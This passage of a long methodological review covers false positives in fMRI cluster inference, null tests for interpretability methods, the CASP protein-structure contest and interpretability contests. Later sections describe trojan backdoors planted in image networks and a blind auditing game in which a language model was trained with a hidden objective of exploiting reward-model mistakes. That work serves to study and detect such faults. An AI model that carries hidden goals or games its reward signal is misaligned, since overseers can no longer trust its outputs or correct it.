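| Use cluster inference | 79% | about 14,900 |
| Use a threshold of p = 0.01 or looser | 24% | about 3,600 |

The shares come from small samples of papers, and Nichols called the estimate rough. He did not claim that the roughly 3,500 papers were wrong, since a strong effect would remain significant with a better method. The same calculation gives about 13,000 papers that had original data but did not correct for multiple comparisons, which is the fault the dead salmon study exposed. That fault was therefore probably several times more common than the worst form of the one that Eklund and colleagues found.

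### The 2018 reanalysis

Critics had also objected to the invented timetables. Some thought that the events were too close together or that comparing a single task with rest was unrealistic. Flandin and Friston thought it was a mistake to give everyone the same timetable, because any fluctuation that people shared, such as a drift in the scanner's signal, could match the timetable by chance and look like a response.

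*Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) tested these objections with two new designs. Both compared two made-up tasks and left longer gaps between events, and the second also gave each person a different order and timing. Neither design lowered the error rates, and the individual schedules, if anything, raised them slightly. The unusual timetables that drew the objections therefore do not explain the inflated rates.

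The researchers also investigated why the permutation test had failed for single groups. They tried transforming the data, reducing the influence of outliers, correcting more thoroughly for head movement and several other remedies, but none worked for all the scans. Maps of the false clusters, particularly for Oulu, then suggested that the large veins that drain the brain were a source of the problem. The signal there happened to follow the pretended tasks in many people. An artifact shared by two groups cancels out when they are compared, but in a single group it looks like activity. The Oulu voxels had at least twice the volume of the others, which made those scans more vulnerable to this noise.

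The ICA FIX software separates a scan into components and removes those that a trained classifier identifies as noise. When the researchers combined it with a two-sided test, which looks for both increases and decreases, the permutation test reached the correct error rate for Beijing and Cambridge. For Oulu, they first had to retrain the classifier on hand-labelled components from 10 Oulu participants. They found this remedy only after trying many others on the same three collections, so it needs testing on new scans.

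Cleaning the data did not bring the false positive rate of FSL's standard method, which relies on random field theory, down to 5%. That method was still affected by the wrong correlation shape and the uneven smoothness, which the permutation test avoids. Lowering the nominal error rate from 5% to 1% did not solve the problem either. It should have removed four fifths of the false positives, but it removed only about 31%, because the theory was least accurate for the very large clusters that a stricter test relies on.

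The 2018 paper also revised the estimate of affected studies to about 2,500 out of 23,000. This proportion, just over a tenth, is close to Nichols's earlier figure.

### Whether resting scans are a true null

People at rest still think. Scott Slotnick objected that resting scans reflect this ordinary brain activity, including that of the default network, a set of regions that are active when a person is not doing a task. On this view, some of the supposed false positives reflected real brain activity.

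The objection is weak for comparisons of two groups. If a researcher splits similar healthy people into two groups at random, there is no true difference between the groups, regardless of their brain activity. The standard methods still had false positive rates above 5% in these comparisons, while the permutation test did not. Eklund and colleagues also cite measurements that found the long tail in the correlations in phantoms, so the tail does not depend on brain activity.

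The objection is stronger for single groups, where the null holds only if nothing in the scans tends to follow the pretended task in the same way across people. Flandin and Friston argued that the permutation test's failure showed that this condition was not met, and the vein artifacts partly support this. A researcher who reported a vein as brain activity would still be mistaken, so these cases should count as practical errors. But they are poor evidence against random field theory, which is not about where a signal comes from.

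Null data can also make a method look better than it is. On resting scans, FLAME1, an option in FSL, had much lower error rates than the other methods, often below 5%. FLAME1 estimates how much the true effect varies between people and does not allow the estimate to be negative. In resting scans the true effect is zero for everyone, so any error in the estimate makes it too high, and the test becomes too cautious. When Eklund and colleagues compared groups from a real task, in which everyone had an effect but the groups did not differ, FLAME1 produced as many false positives as FSL's standard method. The resting scans had realistic noise but lacked the variation between people that a real task produces.

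Like the shuffled RNA data, resting scans cannot be used to measure how often a method misses real effects. A program that never reported activity would have a false positive rate of zero. Single-voxel analysis passed the resting-scan test, but researchers seldom use it with a familywise correction because it detects too little. Blurring can also hide a small active area in its surroundings. Stelzer and colleagues calculated that with a blur twice as wide as a voxel, more than 90% of the signal in each voxel comes from its neighbours. To find out how often effects are hidden this way, researchers need scans that contain an effect whose size and location are known.

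## Null tests for interpretability methods

Resting scans were an imperfect null because people at rest still think. Interpretability researchers can build a cleaner null by erasing what a neural network has learned while keeping its architecture and inputs. If a method still finds a convincing feature or circuit in the erased network, finding one in the trained network is not evidence of anything that network learned.

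### Ways to build a null

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan of a dead salmon, lists several null tests. Studies of particular tools have added others. Each null removes something different, so scoring above it rules out a different explanation for a high score.

| Null | What the researcher changes | Explanation ruled out if the real score is clearly higher |
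|---|---|---|
| Full randomisation | Replaces every weight with a random number | The architecture and the input are enough |
| Randomised layers | Keeps the learned word vectors and randomises the rest | The word vectors are enough |
| Reinitialised block | Randomises one block of layers | The rest of the network is enough |
| Rotation | Rotates the activations at random | Any other set of axes would do as well |
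| Shuffled labels | Pairs each input with another input's label | The probe can fit any labels |
| Frozen tool | Fixes part of the interpreting tool at random values | The tool does not need to learn that part |
| Wording-only floor | Replaces the activations with counts of words and letters | The wording of the input is enough |

A null is useful only if it disrupts what the claim is about. Rotation multiplies the activations *h* by a random matrix *Q* that preserves lengths and angles. Each new unit is a mixture of the old ones, so rotation is a good test of a claim that single units represent single concepts. It cannot test a linear probe, because if the probe's direction was *φ*, the rotated direction *Qφ* gives (*Qφ*)·(*Qh*) = *φ·h*, and the accuracy stays the same.

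### Probing a randomised language model

Researchers have used random networks as controls for years. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a prediction, can look plausible even when the network's weights are randomised. Around the same time, other researchers found that probes could recover linguistic information from randomised networks with high accuracy.

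*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example using BERT, a widely studied language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the activations correlated with whether the review was positive. Many of the patterns they tested correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons. They expected a correction to remove the correlations, but it would not explain why the probe did better than chance.

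The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the random seed or the dataset, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for their number.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Claim mismatch: the researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another, for example by treating a probe's accuracy as proof that the network computes the property.

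The BERT example combines estimation error with claim mismatch. To guard against the mismatch, the paper proposes comparing the real score with scores from many randomised networks instead of with random guessing. If *B* is the number of randomised networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 randomised networks match the trained network's score, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. If none do, p is about 0.01. Twenty randomised networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches that score. A researcher who repeats the test at every layer has to correct for the number of layers.

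The paper applied the test to three properties that researchers often probe for, using 100 randomised networks each time.

| Property | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT, all weights randomised | Every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the randomised networks |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT, all weights randomised | Only the middle layers were significantly better |
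| Location of a place | Pythia-160m, word vectors kept | The last layers were significantly better |

The sentiment result undermines the use of this probe's accuracy as evidence that BERT works out sentiment. A random network gives each word its own consistent vector, so the average over a sentence reflects roughly which words occurred, and a probe can learn from this that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews. However, the result does not show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. The trained network's advantage grew in later layers, and a larger or harder test might have made it significant.

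The location test kept the learned word vectors, which alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. Comparing the layers with guessing would have made information already in the word vectors look like the layers' contribution.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

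Random networks also produce features that look interpretable. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions. One was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the word vectors. As a control, they fed the trained model new random noise in place of each word's vector every time the word appeared.

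To score a learned direction, they showed a language model some passages that activated it and asked for a description. The language model then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages had activated the direction. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for the two versions.

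The scores did not always overlap. Random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low. An earlier study of one-layer transformers had also found that such scores separated trained networks from random ones, and a study of networks trained on chess games found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues' result therefore shows that a high average score can occur without learning, but not that it usually does.

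The main reply is that a random network still carries structure from its input. Suppose a word's vector is a sparse sum of directions, *x* = Σ *zᵢdᵢ*. A layer that multiplies it by a random matrix *W* produces

W x = Σ zᵢ (W dᵢ)

The directions have changed, but the strengths *zᵢ* are the same and just as sparse. So an autoencoder may find a direction that responds to "cat" in a random network because the network passes that information along. Real layers are not linear, so Heap and colleagues also sent artificial data through a small random network with a nonlinear step. The output was still easy to describe as a sparse sum, even when the input was Gaussian noise. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

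If this reply is right, the autoencoder has made no mistake about the random network. The mistake would be to infer from the same score that a trained network has learned abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that does separate the two. For each learned direction, they calculated what share *pₜ* of its total activation fell on each word or word fragment *t*, and then the entropy:

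entropy = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A direction that responds only to "cat" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits.

| Version | Descriptions of the directions | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Accurate | Rises in later layers |
| Randomised | Often about as accurate | Tends to stay low |
| Noise in place of words | Near chance | High throughout |

Entropy alone does not measure abstraction, since noise also scored high on it. But a direction that responds to many different words and still fits a short description is much harder to explain without learning. Heap and colleagues present the measure as a preliminary demonstration. It does not catch every simple feature, since a direction that responds to any capitalised word would also have high entropy.

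### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder computes the strengths, and its decoder holds the directions. They trained three restricted versions alongside ordinary ones:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
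- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns to which each unit responds stay random, while the thresholds for activity and the decoder learn.

They used activations from the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 directions, and compared the restricted and ordinary autoencoders on common measures. Interpretability is how accurately a language model predicts which passages activate a direction, given a description of that direction. Sparse probing here uses the single best direction to recognise a concept. Causal editing tries to change one fact without changing others, for example making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

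On Gemma, the headline scores for restricted autoencoders are close to those for ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. However, the restricted scores do not all come from the same restricted version. The table gives the full results for BatchTopK autoencoders with about 160 active directions per input.

| Version | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: explained variance | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
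|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

The probing score of 0.69 on Gemma came from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing, and the editing score of 0.73 came from the soft-frozen decoder, which did worse at probing. No restricted version matched the ordinary autoencoder on every measure. Across all the models, layers and designs in the comparison, the ordinary version was significantly better in 30 of 30 tests of explained variance, 21 of 30 of probing and 20 of 30 of editing. With only three training runs per version, the remaining differences may have been real but too small to detect.

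A partly frozen tool can still learn. Sparse probing ignores the decoder's directions, as Chanin's shuffling test showed, so we would expect the frozen-decoder version to probe well, because its encoder is fully trained. On Gemma, the probing and editing scores both fell noticeably when the part they depend on was frozen. Freezing the encoder lowered the probing score from 0.72 to 0.64, where guessing gives 0.50, and freezing the decoder lowered the editing score from 0.72 to 0.55.

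The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of any starting direction lying within the permitted distance of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and concluded that the directions can make only vanishingly small adjustments. The calculation does show that no direction can line up exactly with the feature. But suppose a direction *d₀* starts at right angles to a feature *f*, as random directions nearly do in 2,304 dimensions. It can move to

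d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 f

A decoder direction that starts with a cosine similarity of 0 to a feature can reach 0.6 without breaking the restriction on how far it may move from its random starting point. A typical random direction has a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a good deal about the features, and its success does not show that random directions are enough. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a tighter limit, requiring a similarity of at least 0.95 to the starting direction, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 to the feature. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

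The Llama results show a different problem, with the editing measure. One frozen-decoder JumpReLU autoencoder explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the ordinary version. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others, so it should score about 0.5. On Llama, then, all the autoencoders in the table were barely better than doing nothing, and their similar scores are weak evidence of what any of them had learned.

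Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of sparse autoencoders. The evidence supports the more limited version of that criticism. An interpretability score such as 0.88 means little by itself, because a soft-frozen autoencoder reached it too. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three restricted versions on the same data and report the gap on each measure separately. This is good advice, as long as readers also consider which part of the autoencoder each measure uses.

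### Probes that beat the wording of the text

A network is not the only possible source of a null. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe with a floor, the best score that a classifier can learn from a simple description of the input. For sentences, the description counts short sequences of words and letters, so it involves no language model at all. The ceiling is the best score that the full input could support. Garg then calculates

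share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 0.6 and the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.8 is halfway between them. The ceiling is usually unknown for language models, so Garg sets it to 1.

Truth is the case that passes most clearly. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that language models represent whether a statement is true along a direction in their activations. Some of their statements compared numbers, and on these the floor alone reached an accuracy of 0.97–0.99, because a sentence that begins "ninety is larger than" is usually true. A high probe score on those statements therefore shows almost nothing.

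But Marks and Tegmark had also trained probes on one kind of statement and tested them on another. Garg trained the floor on the number comparisons and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, where number words don't help. The table compares this and other floors with the published probes.

| Property | Measure | Wording-only floor | Published probes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Truth: trained on numbers, tested on translations | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 |
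| Truth: trained on cities, tested on negated translations | Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Location of places worldwide | R² | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Location of places in New York City | R² | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Age, gender, education and status of a chat user | Accuracy | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

In the first row, the probe recovered 94% of the headroom. This is strong evidence that the activations contain information related to truth that is shared across very different subjects and that a simple classifier cannot extract from the wording. The information could still be about something closely related to truth, such as the plausibility the model assigns to a statement. Garg also notes that the comparison cannot show whether the model uses the information.

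The other rows show why a score has to be reported with its floor. The New York probes did no better than predictions from the spelling of the place names, which often include a borough or a number. The probes for user attributes also did no better than predictions from the text, because the conversations came from role-play in which the speaker was meant to reveal the attribute. These data therefore cannot settle whether the model represents the attribute.

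The floor depends on how much information the researcher gives the simple classifier. Garg demonstrates this with Othello, a board game in which a move can flip the opponent's discs. A network trained on lists of moves seems to track the board, and a linear probe for black, white and empty squares was 74% accurate. A simple classifier given only the move number and the square's position reached 62%. Another, also given who last placed a disc on each square but no information about flips, reached 80%. The probe therefore beats the first floor but not the second. When the squares were labelled "mine", "theirs" and "empty" for the player to move, a linear probe reached 99% against a floor of 81%. The network therefore does represent the flips, but in terms of whose disc is on each square rather than whether it is black or white.

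### When several explanations are right

A method can outperform every null and still identify only one of several explanations that fit. This differs from the other sciences, where, for example, a knee scan may be ambiguous but the meniscus is either torn or intact. A researcher who knows every weight in a neural network can still find that two different circuits are each enough to produce the behaviour.

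*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves this with a network small enough to search completely. The network's input *X* is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals *X*. There are four possible circuits: neither component, A alone, B alone, or both. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every component outside it to zero.

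On ordinary inputs, A alone, B alone, and the pair together each give the right answer every time. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but doesn't determine whether to pick A or B, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

The researcher can separate the candidates by also forcing components to chosen values and checking whether each circuit predicts the result.

| Proposed circuit | Ordinary inputs | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
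|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Wrong when X = 1 | Always wrong | Always wrong |
| A alone | Right | Right | Wrong when X = 0 |
| B alone | Right | Wrong when X = 0 | Right |
| A and B | Right | Right | Right |

If A is forced to 1, the real network outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit with B alone leaves A out, so it predicts that the output will still follow *X*. Only the circuit with both components passes every test. The extra interventions rule out circuits much as the second frequency in Wirgin's mirror problem ruled out positions that had fitted the first. The interventions to add are obvious in this network, but nobody knows in advance which ones would separate the candidate circuits in a large network, where a backup pathway may operate only on some inputs.

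The same problem appears in less artificial searches. According to the paper, Méloux and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched toy networks in two ways. They either looked for circuits that reproduce the behaviour and then interpreted them, or started from a candidate algorithm and looked for parts of the network that match it. Both approaches produced many incompatible explanations, even for random networks, and many circuits remained after the researchers kept only those that were both accurate and minimal. The paper also cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that existing algorithm-first methods can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. These methods need a map from activations to the algorithm's variables, and a flexible enough map can match well even if the network does not implement the algorithm.

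This complicates testbeds with a planted mechanism. Suppose a benchmark plants a mechanism in A, and training also creates a working copy in B. A method that reports B has found a sufficient circuit, but the benchmark counts the report as an error. InterpBench tried to discourage such copies in its later networks by swapping several components outside the planted mechanism at once.

In the two-component network, the spare circuit is an incomplete description, because the full circuit contains both components. A researcher who believes that each network has one true algorithm could raise this objection, but she could establish it only with the additional interventions. The paper recommends that when a method cannot choose between explanations that fit the evidence, it should report all of them. A benchmark could likewise score proposed circuits on how well they predict the results of a stated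 set of interventions, and accept any that pass, including the planted circuit.

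## Blind prediction contests: protein structure and interpretability

A benchmark can also score predictions against measurements that nobody has published yet. Biologists have run a contest like this for protein shapes since 1994, and methods that did well in it also worked on new proteins afterwards.

### How CASP works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is easy to find out, but measuring the shape is slow and expensive. Every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) tests how well computer programs can predict the shape from the sequence. CASP (2026) describes the procedure:

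1. Laboratories offer structures that they have just solved or are about to solve. They keep them out of papers, preprints, conference talks and the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, until the predictions are in.
2. The organisers publish the sequences, and teams submit predicted structures by a deadline.
3. The laboratories hand over the measured positions of the atoms, and the organisers calculate the scores.
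4. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the category they judge, analyse the results and rank the teams.
5. The organisers publish the predictions and scores, and a journal publishes the assessors' reports.

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that 110 research groups used 200 methods to make more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets in 2024.

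The best-known score is the global distance test (GDT_TS):

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the largest percentage of amino acids that can be brought within 1 ångström of their measured positions by moving and rotating the predicted structure as a whole. P₂, P₄ and P₈ are defined the same way for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. Neighbouring amino acids in a chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart. If a prediction places 60% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8, its score is 82.5 out of 100.

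### The record from 1994 to 2026

In the early rounds, assessors mostly asked whether the methods were useful at all. In 2018, entrants predicted the overall fold of most proteins correctly for the first time. The first version of AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, won that year. AlphaFold 2 entered in 2020. In that round, the median score of the best prediction for each single protein was above 90, and many predictions were about as close to the measured structure as experimental error allows. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* recounts that AlphaFold 2's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

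In 2022, accuracy rose sharply for complexes, in which several proteins bind together. Progress then slowed. The table gives the results for 2024, when many teams built on AlphaFold 2 or the newly released AlphaFold 3.

| What teams had to predict | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | The best predictions had the right fold for every target, but scores barely improved on 2022 |
| Protein complexes | The leading teams predicted slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy |
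| Antibodies bound to their targets | Poor scores for three of eight targets |
| RNA | Almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was known |
| Drug-like molecules bound to proteins | AlphaFold 3 placed roughly half of them to within 1 ångström |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | Partial success on five of ten targets |

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the result for single proteins in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, and *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports the one for complexes. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think RNA structure remains hard to predict mainly because the Protein Data Bank holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, which leaves neural networks with little training data.

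For the 2026 round, the organisers therefore asked for difficult targets: antibody complexes, RNA and DNA, drug-like molecules, molecules with several shapes, and proteins that are very large or have few known relatives. The conference opened in Rome at the end of November. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took several first places, including those for single proteins and antibody complexes, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua based on information from the centre. The team's system runs several prediction programs and picks the best output. A team can place first without making accurate predictions, so these results do not show whether anyone solved the hard categories.

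The contest is fairly cheap to run. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* records a US government grant of $638,990 for the 2023 fiscal year, for a project due to end in May 2025. In November 2026, the contest's website still named an NIH institute as its sponsor. The grant does not have to pay for the most expensive part, the measured structures, because laboratories solve these for their own research. They supplied about 1,300 targets over the first sixteen rounds.

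### Why researchers could trust the scores

The design avoids most of the faults that misled researchers in other fields. The correct answer comes from an experiment, and entrants receive none of its data. In the fastMRI contests, by contrast, the reference image contained the same noisy measurements that the methods received. The design also uses no simulator, so a method cannot gain from sharing a simulator's equations.

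Entrants also cannot tune a method to unreleased answers. They can tune it to the targets of earlier rounds, but a method that exploited some peculiarity of those targets would probably do worse on the next set. AlphaFold 2 and the methods built on it remained at least as accurate on single proteins when tested on new targets in 2022 and 2024, which is better evidence for them than the 2020 scores alone.

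CASP's targets are real examples of the task, since a biologist with a new sequence faces the same problem as an entrant. A high score suggests that a method will work on other proteins, provided they resemble the targets. This is a weaker assumption than the one needed for causal discovery benchmarks, that real data resemble simulated data.

Entrants also have little room to report only their successes. The organisers publish every prediction, and the ranking penalises teams for skipping targets. The assessors give no recognition to teams that do not describe their methods. In 2024, the organisers ran AlphaFold 3 and an older program, AutoDock Vina, as controls on the drug-like molecules. AlphaFold 3 beat every team that entered, which comparing only the entrants would not have shown. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also reported that progress seemed to have stalled and that predictions of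 RNA without a known relative were "woefully inadequate".

### What a blind test can still miss

Laboratories can offer only structures they chose to study and managed to solve. Many stretches of protein have no fixed shape, so there is no single structure to measure. The organisers also favour difficult targets. For 2026, CASP told laboratories that a target was probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 could already model it well. This makes sense for a contest meant to encourage progress, but it means the average score no longer estimates how well methods do on a typical protein. It could also distort the ranking. If two methods are equally good on average but fail on different proteins, choosing targets on which the first fails will make the second look better.

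Predictors in a blind contest can still have access to structures similar to the hidden ones. The drug-like molecules in 2024 were bound to well-known proteins, and the Protein Data Bank already held structures of those proteins with other molecules attached. Only one target tested the search for a new class of molecule. One group predicted it accurately, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate study in which accuracy fell dramatically for unfamiliar complexes. Very few of the single proteins had only a handful of known relatives, so the excellent scores are weak evidence of how well methods handle such proteins.

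Entrants may also receive information that researchers would not have. Before 2024, the organisers always told teams how many copies of each protein a complex contained, which biologists often do not know. When the organisers withheld this in 2024, many groups still worked it out for about 70% of the targets, usually from related complexes. The earlier scores were therefore somewhat too optimistic for the remaining complexes, even though nobody had seen the answers.

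A single score can hide an important error. If a prediction for a protein of 200 amino acids is perfect except for a loop of 10 that is far out of place, all four percentages are 95 and so is the score, yet the loop may be the part that binds to another molecule. For one 2024 target, part of a bacterial defence system, most groups predicted the main structure correctly but gave the wrong orientation to the loop that attaches the protein to its partner. Yuan and colleagues add that larger proteins tend to score lower partly because of how GDT_TS works, since a small error in one place can shift distant parts of a large structure by several ångströms.

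Drug designers also need to know how strongly a molecule binds, and a correct structure may not be enough to predict this. The predicted strengths agreed only moderately with the measured ones (a rank correlation of 0.42), and giving teams the measured structures did not improve their predictions.

The measured structures also contain errors. Yuan and colleagues found that predictions scored lower on targets whose measured structures had poor resolution or broke more rules of chemistry. In one case, most programs predicted a spiral where the experiment showed a flexible loop, and the assessors suspect that both shapes occur. For three other targets, an assessor used the predictions to suggest improvements to the measured structure. This is useful to biologists, but if laboratories routinely corrected their structures to match the predictions, the structures would no longer be independent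 of the predictions.

These limits affect how widely the results apply, and the organisers have reduced some of them by changing the targets and the information they give out. The main conclusion that programs can now predict the structures of most single proteins still holds.

### Contests on planted faults

Interpretability researchers have also run contests, usually on faults that someone deliberately put into a network. One such fault is a trojan, a hidden rule that makes a network give a wrong output whenever its input contains a certain trigger. For example, a researcher could add a small green star to some training photographs and label them "goldfish". The trained network would then classify any picture with the star as a goldfish.

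*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest to develop tools that help people find trojans in image-recognition networks. Entries were judged by whether crowdworkers could identify the trojans with the tools' help. They set a new record on a benchmark from 2023, but reliably diagnosing trojans remained difficult. Testing the tools with people was a good choice, since a tool meant for human oversight is of little use if people cannot understand its output. However, the benchmark was already public, so although the crowdworkers had to find the triggers, developers could adjust their tools to trojans they already knew.

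*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) explains that although security researchers worry most about invisible triggers, such tests use visible ones because a person has to be able to recognise the trigger when a tool displays it. It also notes that networks tend to learn trojans as particularly strong associations, so a tool that finds a trojan may still miss weaker associations learned from ordinary training data. Failure to find a trojan is stronger evidence than success because the test favours the tool, just as data built to suit an autoencoder favours the autoencoder.

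In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind auditing game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to seek high ratings from reward models, the programs that grade its answers during training, even if that meant exploiting the programs' mistakes. Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model without being told about this objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it.

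The game showed that people can uncover a planted objective without being told what to look for. It is weaker evidence for interpretability methods. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they could also question the model and search its training data, which contained the material used to plant the objective. Only one team was restricted to prompts, so the difference in results could also be due to that team's skill. All four teams studied the same model, while CASP scored its entrants on 101 targets. Traces of narrow finetuning in other model organisms also suggest that a planted objective may be easier to find than a natural one.

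### Hidden answers and realistic cases

A contest can hide its answers without using realistic cases. Hiding the answers prevents entrants from tuning their methods to fit them or choosing a favourable interpretation afterwards, while using realistic cases makes the results more likely to apply to real problems.

| | Answer available to developers | Answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fault or mechanism planted by researchers | InterpBench | The 2025 auditing game |
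| Case that arose without planting | The "Mary" circuit in GPT-2 small | CASP |

If planting an objective leaves a mark in the network, a team can find the mark without having seen the answer. Keeping the answer secret makes the result fair, but no more relevant to ordinary models. GPT-2 small is a real language model, but researchers already know the published circuit for the "Mary" task, and nobody has independently measured the right answer.

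### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

A contest announced for 2026 comes closer to CASP because it tests methods on models without planted faults. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses leading entries from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a competition in which AI systems solve difficult mathematical problems. A model can reach the right answer by sound reasoning or by a shortcut that happens to work. For problems a model solved correctly, entrants have to judge whether it would still get the right answer if the problem were changed.

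The organisers start with a problem that a model solves correctly and produce variants of it. They might reword the problem, rename its variables, add irrelevant information or introduce typing errors. For many problems, mathematicians have also written a short program that computes the answer from the numbers in the question. In a problem about a triangle, for example, the organisers can change the lengths of the sides and still know the correct answer. Each test case consists of a problem, a model and a type of change, and its label is

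- 0 if the model gets most of the changed versions wrong
- 1 otherwise

The score is the percentage of labels that a method predicts correctly. The test set contains 30 unpublished problems. With at least eight models, this should give about 240 cases. Entrants submit their programs to the organisers' servers, which have no internet connection.

Preliminary results show that rewording a problem or adding typing errors can substantially lower a model's accuracy. On one problem, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% after rewording. On another, typing errors lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 60% to 30%. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often such drops occur.

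Štefánik and colleagues also tested two simple methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. A probe trained on the model's activations predicted 58% of the labels correctly (± about 8 percentage points), which is hardly distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier that used signs of how confident the model was as it wrote out its reasoning reached 69% (± about 10 points). The organisers planned to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026, after the entrants' methods had been tested on the hidden problems.

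This design shares two of CASP's main strengths. The test problems are secret, and the models were built to solve mathematics, not to test interpretability methods. The labels come from running the models, so no one has to decide in advance which circuit is correct. But the variants are artificial, and it is unclear how closely they match the changes a model would encounter in use.

The labels also measure something narrower than sound reasoning. A model that solves a problem properly might still be misled by irrelevant information. Some variants leave out a necessary fact, and a model that answers them anyway has missed the gap but may not have used a shortcut on the original problem. The labels depend on the cut-off too, since with ten variants a model that fails four counts as robust and one that fails six does not. An earlier description on the website of the Fields Model Initiative's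 *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* required a robust model to pass every check. The organisers intend to leave out unclear cases, which makes the labels more reliable but the task easier than judging every answer.

A more serious problem is that a method could win without interpreting anything. The rules allow entrants to use any statistics about a model's behaviour, and each submission gets an hour per problem on a machine with eight graphics processors. A program could reword the problem several times, run the model on each version and check whether the answers agree. The published rules do not seem to forbid this. It would be a practical way to test a model, but its success would not show that anyone had understood the model's reasoning. The planned baselines do not include such a program. Adding one would serve the same purpose as CASP's controls, by showing how much a method gains from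 looking inside the model.

### What could take the place of a measured structure

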